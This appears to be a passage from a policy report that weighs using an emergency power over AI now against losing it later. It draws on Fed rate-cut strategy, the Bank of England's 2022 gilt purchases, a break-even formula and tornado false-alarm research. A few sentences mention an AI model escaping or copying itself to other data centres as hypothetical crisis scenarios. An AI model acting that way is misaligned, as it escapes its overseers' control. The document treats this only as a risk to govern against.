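Interest rates cannot fall far below zero, because savers would hold cash rather than pay a bank to keep their money. Economists call this limit the zero lower bound, although some central banks have set rates slightly below it. The limit rarely mattered when ordinary rates were 5 or 6 per cent. By 2019, economists estimated that the neutral US rate, which neither stimulates nor slows the economy, was only about half a percentage point above inflation. With inflation at the Fed's 2 per cent target, the neutral rate would be about 2.5 per cent.

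People who want to save rate cuts argue that a mild slowdown may pass without help, and that a central bank that uses its cuts on one will have none left for a severe recession. An unnecessary cut may also push up inflation or encourage reckless borrowing. Once rates reach zero, the bank has to turn to less familiar measures, such as buying bonds, or wait for legislators to cut taxes or spend more. The argument resembles the one for saving an AI emergency power, except that each rate cut leaves less room for later ones even if nobody objects to it.

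### Why a bank with little room should cut sooner

John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, rejected this argument in *Living life near the ZLB* (July 2019). He compared an early rate cut to vaccinating a child, which causes brief pain but prevents a disease. He said a central bank with rates far above zero could wait for clearer evidence, but one with rates near zero should cut "at the first sign of economic distress".

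To see why, suppose the economy needs four units of stimulus over the next two years to avoid a deep recession, where one unit is an interest rate cut of one percentage point held for one year.

| Starting rate | When the bank cuts | Size of the cut | Stimulus over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | Now | 2 points | 4 units |
| 2 per cent | After one year | 2 points | 2 units |
| 6 per cent | After one year | 4 points | 4 units |

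The bank that starts with its interest rate at 6 per cent can make up for a late start with a deeper cut. A year's delay halves the stimulus from the bank that starts at 2 per cent, because it doesn't have room to cut further.

A rate cut keeps working for as long as the rate stays low, so the comparison with gunpowder, which burns once, is misleading. If the downturn gets worse in the second year, the bank that waited can cut only to zero, where the bank that cut early already is. If the economy recovers, the early bank can raise rates and regain its room to cut. Its main risk is a false alarm, in which cheap borrowing causes inflation before the bank reverses the cut. The example leaves out any extra boost to confidence from a fresh cut during a panic, which is probably the best remaining reason to wait.

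Williams added that doing too little can leave a central bank with less room to cut interest rates in the next recession. If inflation stays below target for years, people come to expect low inflation, and interest rates settle at a lower level.

His advice drew on research he had done at the Fed two decades earlier. In *Three Lessons for Monetary Policy in a Low Inflation Era*, Reifschneider and Williams (1999) used the Fed's large model of the US economy to simulate shocks similar to those of the previous forty years. They first had the simulated bank follow the Taylor rule, a standard formula that sets the interest rate according to inflation and the gap between actual and normal output. With an inflation target of 4 per cent, the rate was at zero less than 1 per cent of the time. With a target of zero, the rate was at zero 14 per cent of the time, each spell lasted a year and a half on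 average, and deep recessions became more common.

They also tried a rule that responded more strongly to both inflation and output. With a zero inflation target, the bank's rate was at zero 31 per cent of the time under this rule, more than twice as often as under the Taylor rule, yet output varied by about a third less. Although the bank more often had no room left to cut, it needed that room less because it stopped many downturns before they became dangerous. In the model, a bank that saved its cuts for later would have done worse.

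The paper's evidence for cutting before trouble arrives is less direct. Reifschneider and Williams illustrated the idea with a downturn in which the Taylor rule implied that the rate should fall from 2 per cent to minus 2 per cent and then recover over five years. By cutting ahead of the rule, the central bank brought two-year bond yields down to zero a year sooner. But the paper did not include simulations of such a policy across many shocks. Reifschneider and Williams had already found that keeping rates low for longer after a recession removed almost all the harm from the zero bound. That remedy works because investors expect low rates to continue, which reduces long-term borrowing costs immediately, and in the model investors were assumed to fully believe the central bank's promise.

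Other Fed officials were also ready to act early. Richard Clarida, the Fed's vice chair, said the US economy was in a good place but the Fed did not need to wait "until things get so bad", according to Axios' *Fed wants to "vaccinate the economy" with rate cuts* (2019). Investors took Williams's speech as support for a half-point cut at the end of July. A New York Fed spokesman objected that the speech was theoretical, Robb (2019) reported in *Fed's wisest strategy is to cut interest rates at first sign*.

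### Andrew Bailey's case for large purchases and later sales

Once rates are near zero, a central bank can create money to buy government bonds, a policy called quantitative easing (QE). The purchases raise bond prices, which lowers long-term interest rates. In March 2020, as COVID-19 disrupted financial markets, the Bank of England announced £200 billion of purchases and made them as quickly as it could.

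That August the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, argued in *The central bank balance sheet as a policy tool* (2020) that bond purchases seem to work best when sellers cannot find buyers. He said a central bank should then "go big" and "go fast". It should also make sure before the next crisis that it has enough headroom, which could mean selling bonds bought in the last one.

Headroom depends partly on how many bonds are available to buy. Bailey thought there were plenty in 2020, but if shocks kept coming before the Bank had sold anything, it could eventually own most of the safe assets investors needed. It could buy riskier assets such as corporate debt instead, but might lose more money. In 2018 the Bank had planned to keep its bonds until Bank Rate, its policy rate, reached about 1.5 per cent. BloombergQuint's *Bailey Says Negative Rates Are Part of BOE's Policy Toolbox* calls Bailey's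 new emphasis on shrinking the Bank's holdings before raising rates a major change of strategy.

Bailey's reasoning supports some restraint in calm periods. If a purchase achieves more during a panic, buying the same bonds in an ordinary slowdown uses up headroom for a smaller benefit. He called his conclusions tentative because the Bank had only a few episodes to study. But he did not favour restraint once a crisis had begun. Officials who underestimate how much of a tool they have left will save too much of it, and Bailey thought that before the pandemic the Bank had been "too cautious about our remaining firepower".

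### The gilt purchases of September and October 2022

Two years later the Bank briefly bought British government bonds, known as gilts, to stop a panic in the gilt market. Many British employers have promised workers pensions of a fixed amount. When long-term interest rates fall, their pension schemes need more money today to keep those promises. To protect themselves, many schemes used liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to hold more gilts than the schemes could otherwise afford. Gilts gain value when rates fall, which offsets the rising cost of pensions.

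This strategy is vulnerable to falling gilt prices, because lenders then demand more collateral. The government announced a "Growth Plan" on 23 September 2022, and by 28 September the yield on 30-year gilts had risen by 1.3 percentage points in three trading days. The resulting fall in gilt prices meant that LDI funds needed cash immediately.

The pension schemes could have supplied the money. In his speech *Thirteen days in October*, the Bank official Andrew Hauser (2022) pointed out that higher yields had improved the schemes' finances by reducing the cost of future pensions. But the schemes took too long to send the money, so LDI funds started selling gilts, which pushed prices lower and forced more sales.

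On 28 September the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day until 14 October. Six days earlier, it had voted to begin selling the gilts it had bought through QE, and it had to postpone those sales. The Bank would have preferred to make loans, because a loan has an end date and leaves the borrower with the risk of further losses. But LDI funds needed to reduce their debts and had little collateral left to offer.

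The Bank based the length of the programme on how much the funds had to sell and how fast they could sell it, according to an account by Bank staff, *Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023). It also accepted only offers at prices low enough to appeal to sellers who had no better option, because it wanted to support the market without replacing it.

The first purchases, of only £1 billion, lowered the 30-year yield by a full percentage point, Bailey (2022) said in *Monetary policy and financial stability interventions in difficult times*, a speech given the day after the programme ended. That calmed the panic, but Hauser worried that if yields had stayed low, the funds would have had less incentive to fix their problems. Yields rose again as investors realised that the Bank had not restarted QE.

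By the final week there were strong reasons to extend the programme. LDI funds still had a lot to sell, and buyers of index-linked gilts, whose payments rise with inflation, had almost disappeared. The Bank doubled its daily limit to £10 billion on 10 October and began buying index-linked gilts the next day, warning of a "material risk" to financial stability. Hours later in Washington, Bailey made clear that he would not extend the purchases and told the funds they had three days left, according to RNZ's *'Get this done' Bank of England gives UK funds 3-day deadline* (2022). The pound fell below $1.10 and US stocks dropped after his remarks, Bloomberg's *BOE's Bailey Has a Message for Funds* (2022) reported.

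The Bank stopped buying gilts on 14 October, as planned. It had bought £19.3 billion, about three-quarters of it in the last week, although it had originally offered to buy up to £65 billion. It started selling the gilts on 29 November and had sold them all by 12 January 2023. Buyers could ask for the gilts they wanted, and the Bank refused to sell below the market price or to sell gilts whose price had just fallen sharply. Regulators meanwhile took steps to make LDI funds more resilient, so that the Bank would be less likely to need the tool again for the same reason.

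### What the fixed end date achieved and what it risked

The deadline probably made the funds act faster. Alexander and colleagues report that LDI funds sold more to the Bank after Bailey's warning. But the Bank had doubled its daily purchase limit the day before the warning and added index-linked gilts on the day itself, so the deadline was not the only cause. Politics also affected the market. On the last day of purchases, the government replaced its chancellor, and the 30-year yield rose from about 4.3 per cent at midday to 4.8 per cent by late afternoon, according to Stapleton's *Yields rise after chancellor replaced and BoE ends gilt market operations*.

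A short programme also limited the conflict with the Bank's fight against inflation, since buying bonds usually stimulates the economy. *Stable gilts and stable prices* (2024), a post on the Bank staff's blog, Bank Underground, uses a model to estimate that a very long-lasting intervention would have required the Bank to raise its policy rate by another 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. In that model, the effect on the economy depends on how quickly the Bank actually sells the bonds, not on what the public expects it to do. If that is right, the prompt sales did more than the announced end date to keep the purchases from adding to inflation.

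Hauser called the danger a "cliff edge". If the funds had not finished by 14 October, the Bank could have kept its promise only by letting the forced selling resume, which could have caused the crisis that the purchases were meant to prevent. Breaking the promise would have given investors less reason to believe the next deadline.

The Bank had unusually good information when it took this risk. Transaction data showed which gilts the funds held, and the Bank talked to fund managers throughout. Alexander and colleagues accept that in other emergencies officials may be unable to set a credible end date. They would need clear criteria for stopping, and some protection against pressure from investors who want support to continue. Officials restricting an AI model would face the same problem if they did not know how long a fix would take.

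An end date could not satisfy critics who objected to how the Bank had approved the programme. The committee responsible for financial stability had recommended the purchases, but the Bank had only informed the committee that sets interest rates. The economists Buiter and Sibert argued that both committees should have approved the programme because it affected the work of both. Without that approval, they warned, it could lose much of its legitimacy.

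### Confining emergency tools to emergencies

Kevin Warsh, a Fed governor during the 2008 crisis, has made the strongest recent argument for withdrawing emergency measures promptly. He supported the first bond purchases and still does, but he opposed the Fed's decision to buy more in 2010 and resigned soon afterwards. In his April 2025 lecture *Commanding Heights*, Warsh said that after a panic the Fed was "duty-bound to retrace its steps".

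Warsh thinks each intervention makes the next one larger. Cheap borrowing encourages the government to take on more debt, which makes the economy more vulnerable to shocks and forces the Fed to respond more aggressively. He also fears for the Fed's independence in setting interest rates, because Americans deeply dislike inflation and "bailouts and power grabs". This is close to the backlash premise and to Jeffrey Lacker's warning in 2008 that emergency lending entangled the Fed in politics.

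But Warsh objected to crisis measures that became permanent; he did not argue for holding back during a crisis. He also blamed the Fed's loss of support on its failure to control inflation, and suggested that Americans would have forgiven some overreach had prices stayed stable. If he was right, an agency's record at its main job may affect its powers as much as how often it uses them.

Warsh became the Fed's chairman in May 2026. *Fed's Warsh says any balance sheet policy change won't be a surprise* (Derby, 2026) reports that on 1 July he said he still wanted the Fed to own fewer bonds and to rely mainly on interest rates. He promised to move slowly and explain any change in advance. The Fed's balance sheet was then $6.7 trillion, down from a peak of $9 trillion in 2022 but still far above the $4.2 trillion of just before the pandemic. Even an official who strongly favours reversing bond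 purchases may take years to do it, because selling too quickly could unsettle the markets that the purchases had calmed.

The Bank of England has been reducing its QE holdings more actively. In 2022 Hauser said one benefit of selling was extra room for future QE. He noted that if the Bank only waited for repayment, it would hold its last gilt for another 49 years. But selling has been expensive, because the Bank bought many of its bonds at much higher prices, and taxpayers cover its losses. Bank officials have raised their estimate of the total cost of reversing QE to £125 billion, according to City AM's *Gilt rout sparks calls for Bank of England to slow 'unusual' bond*, and some economists want the sales to stop.

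Bailey defended the bond sales in June 2026, saying that critics misunderstood them (Lyon, 2026, *Bank of England's Bailey defends bond sale programme*). In September the Bank overhauled the programme while keeping its policy rate at 3.75 per cent (Lyon, 2026, *How has Bank of England changed its bond sale programme?*).

### Why room to cut rates differs from legal authority

A central bank that cuts its rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent has used half its room to cut, whether people like the cut or not. If it holds back, it still has two percentage points to cut unless something else lowers rates. An official with an emergency power over AI cannot make that calculation, because one order might provoke a new legal limit while ten others might provoke nothing or even win public support. Holding back doesn't guarantee that the power survives, as the Fed found after it let Lehman Brothers fail.

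A central bank can recover its room to cut rates by deciding on its own to raise them once the economy is strong enough, but an official who has lost legal authority needs a legislature to restore it. Ending an unpopular order early may not win back the support lost by issuing it.

Williams's advice therefore applies to only some AI incidents. An early rate cut still helps when a recession deepens, but an order withdrawing one AI model does nothing about a different model a year later. The advice fits better when the early incident could grow into the graver crisis, as in the scenario from Wasil and colleagues. Officials may then be unable to make up for a late order with a stronger one, just as a central bank with rates near zero can't make up for a late cut with a deeper one.

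Bond purchases can run into both kinds of limit, because each purchase leaves fewer bonds to buy and the losses can turn politicians against the policy. Selling the bonds gives the Bank of England more room to buy in the next crisis, but it also makes the losses visible to the taxpayers and legislators whose support the Bank may then need.

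## Weighing a use now against the loss of the power later

An official with an emergency power over AI has to guess how using it now would affect the chance of still having it in a graver crisis. A simple formula helps the official see which guesses determine the answer, though it can't replace them.

### The break-even calculation

The comparison needs four quantities:

- *D* is the harm an order would prevent now, beyond what ordinary measures such as a negotiated fix would achieve.
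- *q* is the chance that using the power causes a curtailment that would not otherwise happen.
- *p* is the chance that a graver crisis comes after the curtailment but before anyone restores the power.
- *L* is the extra harm in that crisis because officials lack the power.

An order does later damage only if it leads to officials losing the power and the crisis then arrives before they get it back. The expected later damage from acting is therefore *q* × *p* × *L*, and acting is better when *D* exceeds this.

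Suppose, for illustration, that *D* is 10, *p* is 0.2 and *L* is 1,000, in any unit that suits both harms, such as lives or millions of dollars. Each percentage point of *q* then adds 2 units to the expected later harm, so the official breaks even when *q* is 5 per cent. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that the early incident will grow into a harm of 1,000 unless the official acts. Preventing that adds 10 units to the expected benefit of acting, which raises the break-even *q* to 10 per cent.

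An official can easily overstate *D* and *L*. The official should subtract from *D* any harm the order does. For the June order against Anthropic, that may have left nothing. *L* should include only the harm that the power would prevent. If a crisis would do 10,000 units of harm and an order would prevent a tenth of it, *L* is 1,000. *L* is also smaller if the power is only partly curtailed, because officials keep some of their tools.

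*p* depends heavily on how long it takes to restore the power. If the chance of a graver crisis is 10 per cent a year, *p* is 19 per cent for a two-year gap and 34 per cent for a four-year gap. Congress took about four years to pass a TikTok law after the courts blocked the first ban.

The pandemic gives a rough upper estimate of *q*. Sixteen of the fifty states, or 32 per cent, cut back their governors' powers after months of orders that affected almost everyone. A *q* of 32 per cent would make the expected loss 64 units, more than three times the benefit of 20. A short order to one company should carry a much lower risk, but there are too few cases to estimate how much lower.

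With so little data, an official could defend a *q* anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent and a *p* from 5 to 40 per cent. The expected loss would then lie between 0.5 and 80 units, so a benefit of 20 could be forty times the loss or a quarter of it. The formula often won't settle whether to use the power now, but the official can still use it to decide whether to spend the next hour studying the chance of a backlash or the chance that the incident will grow.

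The official can also use less of the power. Suppose a full shutdown prevents 10 units of harm with a *q* of 8 per cent, while limiting the model to vetted users prevents 8 units with a *q* of 2 per cent. After subtracting the expected loss, the shutdown leaves the world 6 units worse off than not using the power at all, and the narrower order leaves it 4 units better off.

### When holding back also costs the power

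There is also a chance, *h*, that officials will lose a power by not using it, either through disuse or because the public blames them for doing nothing. The expected loss from acting then depends on *q* minus *h*, because acting creates the first risk and avoids the second. If *h* is 3 per cent in the same example, acting is worth another 6 units.

| What the official counts | Value of acting now | Break-even *q* |
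|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented now | 10 | 5% |
| Also a 1% chance that the incident grows to 1,000 | 20 | 10% |
| Also a 3% chance that holding back costs the power | 26 | 13% |

If *h* is larger than *q*, holding back puts the power at more risk than using it does, and the official should act even if the order prevents only a little harm. The Fed's refusal to rescue Lehman may have been such a case, if the bankruptcy forced the Fed into more of the emergency lending that angered Congress. An official who fears a backlash can easily forget *h*, because critics of an order are easier to imagine than critics of a decision not to issue one.

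### The objection from very large stakes

Some people fear an AI catastrophe that would do far more than 1,000 units of harm. If *L* is 1,000,000, *q* is 5 per cent and *p* is still 0.2, the expected harm from acting is 10,000 units, which is 500 times the benefit of 20. The official would have to hold back even if the chance of curtailment were only one in 5,000.

The same reasoning would apply to the next incident. An official facing a crisis with a harm of 1,000 would also hold back, because one a thousand times worse might still be ahead. If every successor thinks this way, nobody ever uses the power and saving it achieves nothing. *L* is then zero, because it counts only the harm that officials would use the power to prevent. An official who saves the power for a later crisis should therefore be able to describe a crisis bad enough to justify using it.

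*p* also needs to be estimated more carefully when *L* is very large, because a crisis a thousand times worse is probably much less likely. If *p* falls by a factor of a thousand while *L* rises by the same factor, the expected loss from acting does not change. The objection works only if the chance of a crisis falls more slowly than its severity rises.

A stronger reply is that the early incident may be the start of the catastrophe. Let *g* be the chance that waiting lets it become as bad as the later crisis. Acting now then prevents an expected loss of *g* × *L* but adds one of *q* × *p* × *L*. *L* cancels out, so the official should act if *g* is greater than *q* × *p*. With a *q* of 5 per cent and a *p* of 0.2, the threshold is 1 per cent. It is the same whether *L* is a thousand or a billion, so enormous stakes don't favour waiting, even though they make the immediate harm almost irrelevant.

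*g* should include only growth that an order would stop now and could not stop later. Such growth could be most of the danger when a model is about to copy itself to other data centres, but it may be close to zero for a flaw the developer can patch next week. Officials can badly misjudge *g* when they don't know how far a problem has already spread, as British advisers did in March 2020.

Another reply is that legislators can restore a lost power, but this helps less than it might seem when the stakes are very large. Even if the prospect of restoration cuts *p* from 20 to 2 per cent, an *L* of 1,000,000 still makes the expected harm 1,000 units, fifty times the benefit. Restoration helps much more if legislators would act during the crisis itself, because *L* then shrinks to the harm done while they debate and vote. Congress moved quickly for a legislature when it gave the Treasury new powers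 within weeks of Lehman's failure, but a delay of weeks could be far too long if an AI model had escaped.

Officials who never use a power also miss out on practice. If using it now would let them prevent an extra 2 per cent of the harm in a later crisis, and there is an even chance of such a crisis, the expected gain is about 1 per cent of *L*. That matches the 1 per cent they expect to lose when *q* is 5 per cent and *p* is 0.2. But drills can provide much of the same practice without provoking anyone. The need for practice therefore favours acting only to the extent that officials would learn things a drill cannot teach, such as how a court or an unwilling company responds to a real order.

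The objection still holds when an incident is unlikely to grow and restraint carries little risk. The OpenAI intrusion was probably such a case once the two companies had stopped it. In such cases, an official who thinks a far graver crisis is reasonably likely may be right to tolerate some harm, as long as there is a point at which the official would act.

### How faster AI progress changes the estimates

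*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing capacity for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year and the models' efficiency about tenfold. Together these could increase AI research effort 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4 per cent. Once AI's contribution rivalled that of people, total research effort would therefore grow far faster than it does now. They expect less acceleration in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

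To show how rapid technological change would affect decisions, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people and institutions to fall behind the technology, partly because many political institutions work to fixed schedules.

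This mismatch affects *p*. Suppose legislators take a year to curtail a power after a controversial order and another two years to restore it, and that a graver crisis has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any year at today's pace. If events speed up, the crisis is likely to come sooner, but the legislative timetable stays the same.

| Speed of events | Crisis comes before curtailment | Crisis comes while the power is missing | Crisis comes after restoration |
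|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 10% | 17% | 73% |
| 5 times as fast | 41% | 38% | 21% |
| 10 times as fast | 65% | 31% | 4% |
| 20 times as fast | 88% | 12% | Under 1% |

A moderate acceleration strengthens the case for holding back, because the crisis is more likely to come while officials lack the power, but a very large one weakens it, because the crisis will probably arrive before legislators can react to the earlier order. Courts can move faster than legislatures, and a judge who blocked an order within weeks could leave officials without the power even if events moved twenty times as fast.

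Faster progress would also bring more early incidents. If each order carries a 5 per cent risk of losing the power, one order a year may be tolerable, but ten separate orders would raise the risk to 40 per cent. An official who expects many incidents has more reason to save orders for the worst ones, or to replace repeated emergency orders with an ordinary rule.

The effect on *D* depends on the incident. If competitors can match a dangerous capability within weeks, withdrawing one model prevents less harm, because people who want to misuse the capability can soon use another model. But if the incident involves a model that is still improving or spreading, each day of delay allows more growth, so *g* rises.

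*L* could also rise or fall. More capable models could do more damage, but an order that takes a day to prepare might then come too late to prevent it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers could help people make better decisions, though human thinking and institutional schedules would still set limits. They also argue that some preparations, including reforms to slow institutions, are possible only before the acceleration begins. If an official saves a power for that period without also making it faster to use, it may be of little value by then.

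### What tornado warnings show about compliance

Officials can also lose some or all compliance with their orders. If one unnecessary order made the next one 5 per cent less effective, the average loss would be the same as from a 5 per cent chance of losing the power completely.

Researchers have measured this "cry wolf" effect in how people respond to tornado warnings. About three-quarters of the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado appears in the warned area during the warning period. The share varies from place to place, so researchers can compare responses across areas.

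In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms, using a regression to account for other factors. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical amount of variation between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. They also estimated that a fall in the national share of false alarms over the period had reduced deaths by 4 to 11 per cent.

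This is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter inferred from the casualties that people ignored warnings, and did not observe whether anyone did. Areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, although the two economists tried to account for such differences.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone about what they had done during 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010, usually within a month. People in counties with a higher share of false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. Yet the county's actual share did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. Either something other than conscious distrust influenced their behaviour, or the false alarm figures reflected some other difference between the counties. The response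 rate was only 11 per cent, and the sample overrepresented women, white people and people over 65.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, found no such effect in four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in twelve southeastern states. Neither the actual share of false alarms in a respondent's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether the person reported taking protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. After a hypothetical false alarm, 58 per cent said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, although 44 per cent said they would be more critical of them.

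The contrast may come partly from the counties Lim and colleagues surveyed. False alarms made up about 88 per cent of warnings in their respondents' counties, and nearly a third of respondents lived where every recent warning had been false. With so many counties near the maximum, the surveys had limited ability to detect a difference between places with good and bad warning records. Respondents also estimated the share of false alarms at only 39 per cent on average, so many had not noticed how often the warnings were wrong. People's statements about how they would respond to a false alarm are weaker evidence than their actual behaviour after one.

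People may also fail to follow a warning because they can't. *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency* (Demuth, Vickery and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia in January 2017. Most were following the threat closely, but many had no safe place to go. The sample is small and excludes the dead, who may have behaved differently. Still, officials who see low compliance should check whether people could have complied before blaming earlier false alarms. Similarly, a company might fail to follow an emergency order because it lacks the technical means to shut down a model quickly.

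Some residents do lose trust in warnings after false alarms. In the town of Carnation, where a warning siren had repeatedly gone off by mistake, one woman told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. The Alabama weather forecaster James Spann says in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* that a high share of false alarms killed people in the state in 2011. These accounts show that the effect is possible, but not how common it is.

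Avoiding false alarms can also do harm. Lim and colleagues note that the share of false alarms has fallen since 2012, but forecasters have also detected a smaller share of tornadoes and given less notice of them. They cite a 2015 study by Ripberger and colleagues, which found that missed tornadoes, like false alarms, reduced people's trust in the National Weather Service and their intention to respond to future warnings. In the formula, this harm belongs in *h*. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning time affected casualties about equally, so they concluded that the service could not save lives simply by trading one for the other.

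A shutdown order is more drastic than a tornado warning, and far fewer people decide whether to obey it. A company's lawyers will probably follow an agency's record more closely than most residents follow the local forecast. Companies also face penalties for ignoring an order, which should keep compliance higher. The tornado research therefore can't give a figure for AI, but it suggests that a few mistaken orders need not destroy compliance.

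When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41 per cent described a reasonable prediction that did not come true, while 35 per cent described a warning made without good cause. People who gave the second definition tended to think false alarms were more frequent, though the link was weak. If an AI official explains the evidence behind an order and the danger never appears, people may be more likely to accept that the order was a reasonable mistake.

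### What models of delegation predict about future discretion

The formula treats *q* as fixed, but a legislature may judge an order partly by what the official has done before. Economists model this kind of relationship as repeated delegation, in which a principal, such as the owner of a firm, repeatedly decides whether to let a better-informed agent make a choice. Here the legislature is the principal and the official is the agent.

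In *Repeated delegation*, Lipnowski and Ramos (2020) consider an agent who assesses possible investments for a principal. In each period the principal either delegates the decision or freezes investment, in which case both get nothing. The agent can tell good projects from bad ones but would like to adopt them all. The principal can't check the agent's judgement directly, so she rewards restraint today by tolerating some bad projects later. The best arrangement works like a budget, in that the more freedom the agent uses today, the less remains for later.

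This is close to the argument for saving an emergency power, which is that an official who passes up doubtful uses earns more freedom to act later. But the principal in the model cannot credibly promise to keep rewarding restraint forever, and the agent inevitably loses autonomy over time. Lipnowski and Ramos compare this to an ageing organisation that takes on fewer projects but chooses better ones. If legislatures behave the same way, restraint may only delay curtailment of the power, and an official who saves it for too long may no longer be free to use it.

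Li, Matouschek and Powell (2014), in *The Burden of Past Promises*, find a different outcome. In their model, the owner of a firm can choose a safe project herself or let an employee decide. The employee's favourite project is always available, but the owner's is available only sometimes, and only he can see when. Suppose the safe project is worth 2 to the owner, her favourite is worth 3 and his is worth 1. If her favourite is available 60 per cent of the time and he chooses it whenever he can, delegating is worth 2.2 to her on average. If he always chooses his own favourite, delegating is worth only 1.

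When the employee picks his own favourite, the owner can't tell whether he betrayed her trust or had no alternative, so she keeps track of his choices over time. If he picks her favourite often enough, she eventually lets him decide permanently. If he doesn't, she takes the decision back permanently or ends the relationship. She puts off the reward or punishment for as long as possible because the prospect of it motivates him. Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power* (2017) illustrates the outcome with the Sears catalogue division, which had gained so much power through past success that executives could not overrule it even when the catalogue was losing money.

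Early luck can decide which ending the employee gets. An official could have the same problem if the first few AI incidents left no mild remedy. Legislators who could not see that might conclude that the official was too fond of drastic orders, which would raise *q* for the next order, however justified it was. An official who had let several doubtful cases pass could expect a lower *q*. Martellini and Menzio's model of hiring makes this connection especially direct, because the principal rewards or punishes the agent by changing the probability of permanently taking over the decision.

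These models simplify politics in important ways. A firm's owner can remember and keep a promise, but elections change who sits in a legislature, and the next majority may feel no obligation to reward an official for past restraint. The official may also have left by then, so a successor would benefit instead. The models also leave out the effects of disuse, because in them the agent never gets worse at choosing projects by waiting.

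They also assume that the agent wants to use discretion too often. That fits an official who enjoys power or wants to look decisive, but not one who avoids orders for fear of lawsuits or criticism and whose legislature wants more action. The legislature might see that official's restraint as timidity and grant no freedom in return.

Li and colleagues also solve a version in which the owner can see which projects are available. If both sides care enough about the future, the employee keeps choosing the owner's favourite project whenever it is available, and she never has to punish him or give up control for good. An AI official could come closer to this by giving legislators the test results and the list of milder measures that were available, in a classified session if necessary. They could then judge the order against the options the official had. A drastic order issued when no milder measure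 was available would do less to raise *q* for the next one.
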